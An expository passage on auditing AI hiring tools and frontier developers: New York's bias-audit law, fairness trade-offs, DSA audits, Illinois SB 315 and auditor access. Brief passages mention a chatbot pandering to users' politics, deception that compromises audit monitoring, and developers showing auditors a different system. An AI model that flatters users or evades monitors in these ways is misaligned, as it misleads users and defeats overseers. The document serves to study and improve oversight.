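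The exclusion can also raise the lowest ratio that an audit reports. In the city's example of a CV-screening tool, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women. The sample includes only 17 of them, less than 1% of the total, and 7 passed. Without them, the lowest ratio is 0.806, for Black men, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Excluding them is statistically defensible, since one more pass would have raised their ratio to 0.90. A better rule would include every group and require the auditor to publish a margin of error with each ratio.

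### What the ratio leaves out

A hiring tool that ignored the applications and picked people at random would do very well in a New York bias audit, because every large group would have a ratio close to 1. The required calculations don't test whether the score predicts job performance, which an industrial psychologist would want to know. One comment on the draft rule, published in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, objected that the audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group".

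The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool is equally accurate for each group. Suppose it passes 30% of men and 30% of women, but chooses well among the men and almost at random among the women. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though many suitable women are rejected while unsuitable women get interviews.

A New York audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it omits characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes these omissions partly to industry lobbying. In 2023 the EEOC settled what *Null Compliance* describes as the first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. A New York audit might not have caught this, because software can reject everyone over 55 and still pass equal shares of each sex and race.

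Pooling can hide a difference even in the characteristics that the audit does measure. Suppose the provider combines the records of two employers, one of which is much more selective:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 300 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Pooled | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 1.18 |

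Women pass at a lower rate than men at each employer but at a higher rate in the pooled figures, because most of the women applied to the employer that passes a larger share of applicants. The pooled audit would give women an impact ratio of 1.00 and men 0.85. Because Employer A contributed its records, it could lawfully publish these results as its own audit, even though its tool passes women at half the rate of men. An auditor could expose the problem by reporting each employer's figures separately, but the rule doesn't require this.

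### Why one tool cannot satisfy every measure of fairness

Groups have equal error rates when they have the same true positive rate, also called recall, and the same false positive rate, which is the share of unsuitable people whom the tool selects. Requiring both equal error rates and equal precision is not a simple remedy, because these measures conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable applicants.

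Suppose the hiring tool has a precision of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.8 for both group A and group B. Half of group A's applicants are suitable, compared with a fifth of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and selected (80% of the suitable) | 400 | 160 |
| All selected (so that 80% are suitable) | 500 | 200 |
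| Unsuitable but selected | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 40 / 800 = 0.05 |

Nothing about the tool's design can change the last row. If b is the base rate, v the precision and t the true positive rate, then

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If v and t are the same for both groups but b differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or selects no suitable applicants. Chouldechova published this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which is about scores that US courts use to predict reoffending. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for scores that mean the same thing in both groups, so that, for example, 70% of the people who score 70 in either group are suitable. With such a score, the average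 for suitable people and the average for unsuitable people can't both be the same across groups unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

New York's measure conflicts with the others too. The tool in the table selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so its impact ratio is 0.40. To reach 0.80 without changing its treatment of group A, it would have to select 400 people from group B. Only 200 of them could be suitable, so its precision for that group could be at most 50%.

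An auditor can calculate the impact ratio without knowing which applicants were suitable, but a low ratio can't distinguish between a biased tool, biased records and real differences among the applicants. The theorems take the base rates as given, whereas a hiring tool's provider needs a source for them. If that source is recruiters' past judgements, the recruiters' prejudices may have produced the difference between the groups, so an employer can't assume that a low ratio merely reflects the applicants.

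### The same CV under different names

Experiments with matched applications can separate these explanations to some extent, because the researchers control who applies. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. They assigned the names at random, so the applicants differed on average only in whether their names sounded white or Black. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 0.67 that differences in qualifications can't explain.

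An auditor can give a hiring tool the same CV under a hundred names in a few minutes. The same experiment with human employers is slow, and an employer who received the same CV twice would become suspicious. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

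Bertrand and Mullainathan recorded what real employers did, while An and colleagues recorded scores and estimated their effect on hiring. Newer models, which may behave differently, have replaced all five in the 2025 study. Still, the direction of the results gives reason not to assume that a language model simply copies the prejudices of human recruiters. A provider that checked only for bias against women would have missed the penalty for Black men.

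An ordinary bias audit would probably miss effects of this size. Lowering a selection rate from 30% to 28% gives an impact ratio of 0.93, and in the example with 700 applicants the standard error was 3.4 points. Applicants also differ in many ways besides their names, so an auditor couldn't attribute a two-point gap to the names even in a large sample.

Name-swapping can't detect the effect of a penalty for career gaps, even if women in the real applicant pool have longer gaps. A proof that changing only the sex field never changes the score has the same weakness. The impact ratio would detect the effect. An auditor should therefore both swap names and calculate the impact ratio, but should not use matched CVs as the test data for a New York audit. Matched CVs would give the groups identical qualifications, so the ratios could be close to 1 even for a tool that treats its real applicants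 very unequally.

### Data on protected characteristics

To calculate an impact ratio, the auditor has to know each applicant's sex and race. This information is often missing because the employer didn't ask for it or the applicant didn't provide it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't allow auditors to infer it, for instance from names. The audit must instead report how many people it left out because their sex or race was unknown.

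Even a modest number of unknowns can make the result almost meaningless. Suppose that, besides the 400 men and 300 women, 100 applicants did not state their sex, and 10 of them passed. If those 10 were men and the other 90 were women, the true impact ratio for women would be 0.53. If the 10 were women and the 90 were men, the selection rates would be almost equal. Either way, the published ratio would be 0.73. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor could easily publish both limits beside the ratio.

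EU data protection law makes some of this information harder to collect. It generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer can compare men and women under the ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups or to check how the hiring tool treats disabled applicants.

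The AI Act's exception originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union's stated reason is that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias. The employer in the example chooses the interview cut-off and attracts its own mix of applicants, so it could create a gap that the provider never saw in testing. Lawmakers also wanted providers to be able to use the exception to prepare before the requirements for high-risk systems apply.

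Article 4a permits organisations to process sensitive data only exceptionally and where strictly necessary, under the safeguards that Article 10(5) of the original Act set for providers. An organisation must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and keep other parties from seeing them. The last condition protects applicants but could make an independent audit difficult, because the employer may be unable to give the records to an outside auditor. Article 4a also doesn't oblige applicants to disclose anything, so an EU employer could still have too many unknowns to calculate a useful ratio.

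## What field studies of New York City's bias audit law found

Local Law 144 took effect on 5 July 2023. A month later, researchers searching online had found 19 audits in a city with thousands of employers, and five of the 19 came from software vendors that the law doesn't bind. Later studies examined why so few audits were public and whether the published ones were any good. In 2025, state auditors reviewed how the city was enforcing the law.

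### A search of 391 employers' websites

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for a bias audit and for the notice telling applicants that a tool will assess them. Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. The rates were little higher among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

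The sample was far from random. Most of the employers were on the list because they hire Cornell graduates, who tend to go into professional jobs. The researchers also added employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the 5% figure. But the students also missed some documents. They didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send by email. When the researchers wrote to the employers, two of the 26 that replied supplied an audit the search had missed.

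An employer with no posted audit hasn't necessarily broken the law. It may not use a covered tool, or it may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. It may also have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is exempt. Or it may be breaking the law, for example by using a covered tool while still looking for an auditor, or by commissioning an audit and keeping the result private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so the researchers could count employers that complied but not those that didn't. They call this "null compliance."

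Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. One employer published its audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered, so even a posted audit can leave it unclear whether the law applies.

### What auditors said about the work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aim but thought it worked badly. One compared it to the first pancake, which has to be made even though it always comes out wrong.

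The interviewees' main complaint was about the law's scope. Before the city finalized its rules, civil society groups had asked it to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it. According to one interviewee, the first hurdle with many clients was whether an audit was worth the money.

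Auditors also had trouble getting data. The vendor often holds the records that the employer's auditor needs, and confidentiality agreements sometimes kept auditors from seeing them. The city's guidance left auditors a lot of freedom in choosing a sample, and one auditor said that, acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, even though the city forbids it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is. If it assumed the same split among the people it selected, the impact ratio would be 1 whatever the tool did.

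Interviewees also disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. Some early audits came from another department of the same employer. Several interviewees sold advice alongside audits, and one argued that helping clients improve their records led to better audits. Two others pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common these practices are. Not every auditor with a published audit agreed to take part, and people who sell audits would benefit from a broader law. But several of the auditors' complaints reflect badly on their own trade, which makes them easier to believe.

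### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, that covered 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

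*Null Compliance* found only 9 of 386 ratios below 0.8, but the two results are closer than they look because a single audit can contain more than twenty ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low and are spread randomly across audits with 20 ratios each, about 38% of audits would have at least one low ratio. Many of the groups are also small, so some of the low ratios are probably due to chance.

The more worrying findings concern the data:

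- In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several audits the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.
- Of the 44 reports, 16% relied on test data. One auditor had a program generate random scores for invented applicants, which would give nearly equal rates whatever the real tool does.
- In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This is impossible under the city's formula, so the auditors must have been dividing by something other than the highest rate.

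Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much the missing data could affect the published ratios. If all the unidentified applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. The first assumption can't hold for every group at once, so the 70% figure is better read as a sign of how uncertain the published ratios are than as an estimate of discrimination.

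Despite the yearly requirement, the team could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. The Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

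The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mostly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the offending employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years. Timko and Schmidt give no number but describe the volume as extremely low. Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance, since a rejected applicant may never learn that a tool was involved.

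The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. No court has found that these were violations, and one company could account for several. Even so, differences of opinion probably don't explain so large a gap, especially as the department hadn't used its own review workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

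How the department chose the 32 companies matters more. It took them from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. It was therefore checking employers that had already published audits, and couldn't detect an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews and checks on whether employers renew their audits. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. Without the second of these, the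 department is unlikely to find out whether its view of compliance is right. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits, and DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers. Both gain if employers expect tougher enforcement, but their accounts of the review agree.)

The department became more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists cases from his first months, including a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment of over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency, but none under Local Law 144. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy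 for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools. It remains unclear whether any employer has paid a penalty for a missing bias audit.

### Why so few audits are public

Researchers and auditors have suggested four main explanations. Under each one, an inspector would find something different at an employer that has posted nothing.

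| Explanation | What an inspector would find |
|---|---|
| Few tools are covered | No scoring tool, or one that recruiters give little weight |
| Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies | An influential tool that the employer has classified as minor |
| Enforcement is light | A tool that the employer knows is covered, and no audit |
| Lawyers advise against publishing | A finished audit that the employer has kept private |

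The most innocent explanation for the small number of audits is that the law covers few tools, and nobody can rule this out. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98% of them use applicant tracking software. But a company can use such software just to store and sort applications, so the gap doesn't show how many tools the law covers.

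There is direct evidence that some employers withhold audits. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors told Groves and colleagues about clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold unfavorable audits, because the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit that uses the published ratios as evidence could cost far more. However, half of the published audits contain at least one low ratio, so low ratios don't deter every employer from publishing.

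If fear of federal enforcement was keeping audits private, more employers should publish them now that the federal government has retreated from the four-fifths rule. If the number of published audits stays flat, employers may still be withholding them for fear of lawsuits, since private plaintiffs could still use the figures.

Light enforcement doesn't explain the earliest results very well, because the students searched four months after the law took effect, when employers couldn't yet know how strict the city would be. It better explains the missing renewals in 2024, although some of those employers may have dropped their tools.

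Employers' discretion is probably the largest factor. Most of the employers that responded gave it as their reason, and the auditors complained about it too. But most employers didn't reply, and one that was breaking the law would have reason to give the same answer. Discretion and light enforcement also reinforce each other, since employers risk little by reading the rule in their own favor if nobody checks.

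To distinguish between the explanations, someone would have to inspect a random sample of employers, including those that have posted nothing, and record which tools they use, how recruiters use the scores and whether an unpublished audit exists. Recruiters' records would be particularly useful. Suppose the employer in the running example says the hiring tool's score is just one factor among several. If the records show that nearly everyone who scores above 70 gets an interview and nearly everyone below is rejected, recruiters are relying on the score more than the employer admits. Vendors' customer lists would also help by showing how many employers have bought a scoring tool without posting an audit.

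The department could collect much of this itself. The Comptroller found that the law allows the department to investigate without a complaint, and the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees, and that study would be a natural place to start.

### Whether hiring became fairer

None of these studies measured whom employers hired, so they can't show whether the law reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know this because of how the law is designed. Comparing the published ratios over time doesn't help much, because the audits rarely identify the version of the tool and the auditors choose data from different periods. In June 2026, Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reported on a Stanford study of tools that can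 pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. A rise in the ratios might therefore not mean that hiring became fairer.

A better study would compare how hiring changed after July 2023 at employers in the city and at similar employers elsewhere that use the same vendor's tool. It would have to include employers that stopped using their tools, like the one that told researchers it had done so for New York jobs. Whether that helped its applicants depends on how biased its recruiters are without the tool, and bias audits don't measure that.

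There are some signs that the law had smaller effects. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it had got clients thinking about responsible use of AI and had given them a single document describing their system. These benefits may well be useful, but they are modest for a law meant to curb discrimination.

### How other states treat bias testing

No other state in Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) has copied New York's published annual audit.

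Colorado came closest to a broad duty to look for discrimination. Its 2024 AI act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each high-risk system every year. In May 2026, before the act came into force, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower law that focuses on notice and disclosure and applies from 1 January 2027.

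Illinois regulates the outcome of using AI in employment decisions and leaves testing to the employer. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in these decisions and required employers to tell people when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The state proposed detailed rules for these notices in May and withdrew them in June, so employers have to work out for themselves what a notice should contain.

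California's employment discrimination rules don't require employers to test for bias, but testing can affect the result of a case. Since October 2025, agencies investigating a complaint about an automated system may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it. Connecticut's new law, which takes full effect in October 2027, lets courts consider similar evidence. Separate California privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027.

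Under California's approach, an employer that expects a bad result still has a reason to test its hiring tool, because having no test could count against it, while New York's approach gives that employer a reason to argue that it needs no audit. But California's rule produces no public figures, and employers may try to keep bad results confidential by having lawyers commission the tests. In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California held that legal privilege may protect some bias tests that Workday, a maker of applicant-screening software, prepared at its lawyers' direction. The underlying data on how its tools performed were not protected, so applicants who sue can still have their own expert calculate the ratios.

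## Audits of a developer's processes, and the access auditors need

A compliance audit examines an organisation's conduct, much as New York's Comptroller examined a city department rather than a hiring tool. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires such audits of the largest online platforms every year, and Illinois will require them of the largest AI developers from 2028.

### From criteria to opinion

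Suppose the provider of the hiring tool has published a promise that, before each monthly release, it will compare the pass rates of men and women on recent applications and a named manager will approve the result. An auditor wants to know whether the provider kept this promise in 2026.

The auditor needs criteria exact enough to check. "Recent applications" could mean the last three months or the last three years, and a provider that chooses between them partly sets the standard it is judged by. The auditor also has to fix the scope, which here is all twelve releases of 2026.

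The auditor reads the test reports, interviews the manager and reruns some of the tests. The list of releases should come from the servers that run the tool, because an untested release would leave no report in the provider's files. If the provider skipped the test for one release and the auditor checks only four of the twelve, the auditor has a two-in-three chance of missing the skipped test.

The auditor then judges whether each failure is material, or serious enough to affect the conclusion. A signature that came a day late probably isn't material, but an untested release probably is. Accountants can express materiality as a sum of money, but AI auditors have no such unit. The auditor's opinion may be favourable, favourable with reservations or adverse, or the auditor may decline to give one for lack of evidence. A favourable opinion here would mean that the provider measured the gap between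 men and women every month, whatever its size.

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and review documents, then report that they found no sign of a breach. For reasonable assurance, the stronger level, they gather enough evidence to state that the company met the criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that aviation and nuclear power also use the concept of reasonable assurance. The DSA requires reasonable assurance, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024).

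Even reasonable assurance leaves some risk of a wrong opinion. The EU's draft rules for DSA audits, described in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), divided this into inherent risk (the company breaks a rule), control risk (its own checks miss the breach) and detection risk (the auditor misses it too). Accountants often multiply the three. If a provider with twelve releases a year had a 30% chance of skipping the test on one of them, and its own checks had a 50% chance of missing that, an auditor who sampled four releases would have a 67% chance of missing it too. The overall risk would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 10%. Checking all twelve releases would bring the detection risk close to zero. Estimates of inherent and control risk for AI developers are largely guesswork.

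### What the Digital Services Act audits found

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company hires its own auditor, who rates compliance as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" and recommends improvements unless the rating is "positive". These services now include ChatGPT, whose search function has 159.1 million EU users, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

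Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, as Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The ratings for individual obligations, which KPMG (2026) compiled, improved in the second year:

| Rating | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
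| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse. Of the 23 services in the second year, 19 received a negative opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The two sets of figures are compatible because a single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. If 6% of ratings were negative and were spread at random, a service with 40 obligations would have a 92% chance of at least one negative rating. The overall opinion therefore barely distinguishes a platform with one minor failing from a platform with many serious ones.

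The percentages in the table also add up to 100, so they seem to leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found 14 provisions without a conclusion in EY's first audit of Facebook, including those on assessing risks to society and protecting children. EY argued that the European Commission, which was investigating Facebook, might hold evidence that EY had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for skipping these provisions, and the consulting firm FTI did reach conclusions about X while the Commission was investigating it.

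Holznagel's criticism of the criteria is more fundamental. EY mostly copied the wording of the law and added Facebook's definitions where it had them. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook takes to mean within 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. An auditor who accepts Facebook's definitions is checking whether the company complies with its own reading of the law, although publishing them is useful because outsiders can now dispute them.

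The accounting firms also declined to give any assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. "Reasonable assurance" about a video platform therefore doesn't cover how the platform chooses videos, though a reader could easily think it does. For YouTube's risk assessment, EY inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds, but its report gives little sign that it questioned them.

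FTI was stricter, and was the only first-year auditor to give negative ratings on managing risks to society. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and replaced FTI with BDO, which reached no conclusion on obligations under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, but the DSA allowed it to replace a critical auditor with one whose industry group advises against reaching conclusions on obligations under investigation.

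Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors, but again refused to verify ages across the whole site. FTI then gave it the same rating in the reports for 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. An auditor can only recommend changes, so even a firm opinion has little effect unless the European Commission acts on it.

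### Illinois's audits of AI developers

Illinois became the first state to require yearly third-party audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The provider of the hiring tool is almost certainly too small to be covered, but the developer of a language model inside the tool might be.

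From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms for the audit:

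- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in the safety of such models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.
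- The report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations, its internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

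The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves the developer to set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that sets lax thresholds could therefore pass every audit, and the prospect of an audit gives it a reason to promise less. Audits are more useful for catching a developer that makes extensive commitments and doesn't keep them.

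California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, rely on published frameworks and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these laws and Illinois's as substantially harmonised, but only Illinois adds what Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls "independent verification". This verification matters most before anything has gone wrong. If a developer skips a promised safety test and no harm follows, there is no incident to report, and outsiders will probably learn of it only from an employee or an investigation. An auditor could discover from the developer's records that the test was skipped.

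### What each kind of access supports

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between access to a model's outputs, to its inner workings, and to information about how the developer built it. Brundage and colleagues add interviews with staff to this list.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
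| Queries only ("black-box") | Choose inputs and examine the outputs | That a failure exists, or was rare among the inputs tested |
| The model's internals ("white-box") | Study the weights and internal calculations, use them to design attacks, train the model further | With more confidence, that a failure or hidden ability is absent |
| Training data and documents ("outside-the-box") | Read data, code, internal test results and records of decisions | Whether the developer followed its process, and where a fault came from |
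| Staff interviews | Ask how people made decisions | Whether practice matched the written policy |

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that queries, like random tests, can't guarantee anything about other inputs without further assumptions. With access to the internals, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure. For language models, the resulting inputs often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. An auditor who can train the model further can also check whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

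Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of access to a system's internals with the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot is limited to collecting conversations in which it doesn't pander. With access to the internals, the auditor could train a second program to guess a user's politics from the chatbot's internal calculations. If no program could tell conservatives from liberals this way, the chatbot would have no basis for treating them differently. But a failed attempt might only mean that the second program was poor, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

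*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because queries provide evidence about the actual system, work for any type of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so the disagreement over access is narrower than the titles suggest. For a compliance audit, documents and interviews probably matter more than queries or access to weights, because queries can't show whether managers reviewed the safety tests before a release.

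Developers' strongest objection to deeper access is that it could expose trade secrets, or the model itself, to theft. As safeguards, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the weights, work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or accept legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. The remote option is the least mature, because some combinations of results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested a system that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models not in commercial use.

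Illinois chose the secure room and confidentiality. That should answer most of the objection, though an auditor who can't take notes or copies will find it harder to defend an unwelcome finding. The statute refers to "materials" without specifying whether these include the model.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose labelling them with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

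| Level | Typical work | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of queries, some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to internals, repeating some of the developer's tests | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
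| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring with full access | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. A company can show the auditor a better system than the one its users get, and AAL-1 relies largely on the company's assurance that it hasn't. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the model being examined is the one in use.

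Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but they concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. The labels would also prevent a common misreading of "we found no evidence of a problem", which means much less after three weeks of queries than after a year with full access.

SB 315 doesn't specify a level. An auditor could meet its terms by reviewing documents, or use them to justify an audit close to AAL-2. The penalties do little to encourage the more thorough audit, because at these prices the maximum fine for a first missed audit is about the cost of one AAL-2 audit. The law therefore relies heavily on developers' concern for their reputation.

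### Who pays, who chooses and who accredits

Under both the DSA and SB 315, the company chooses and pays its auditor. A ban on fees that depend on the result is a sensible start, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring next year's contract. SB 315 would not stop a developer from changing auditors after a critical report, as X did.

Dependence on a single client makes this worse. Other fields often consider an auditor's independence threatened once one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist firm that earned $1 million of its $5 million revenue from one AI developer would be at 20%, and it would have few other developers to work for. A large accounting firm would easily stay under the limit, but the DSA audits suggest that size doesn't make auditors willing to judge algorithms. Many people with the right expertise also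 own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs.

Illinois requires auditors to be competent but assigns no one to accredit them, and New York City's hiring audits have the same gap. In the EU, a state must designate notified bodies. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and a body to oversee auditors. The body would be modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States and could revoke accreditation.

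Accreditation would help to exclude incompetent auditors, but developers could still pick the most lenient of the competent ones. Having the state assign auditors would be a more direct remedy, because a developer could no longer drop an auditor whose report it disliked. SB 315 already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, and lawmakers could add the audit fees to that charge. However, the state would need enough expertise to choose well, and officials can come under political pressure too.

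## Changes to the system after it has been assessed

An audit report describes the system as it was during the audit, however independent the auditor is. The provider of the hiring tool may retrain it a week later, and the employer may start advertising different jobs.

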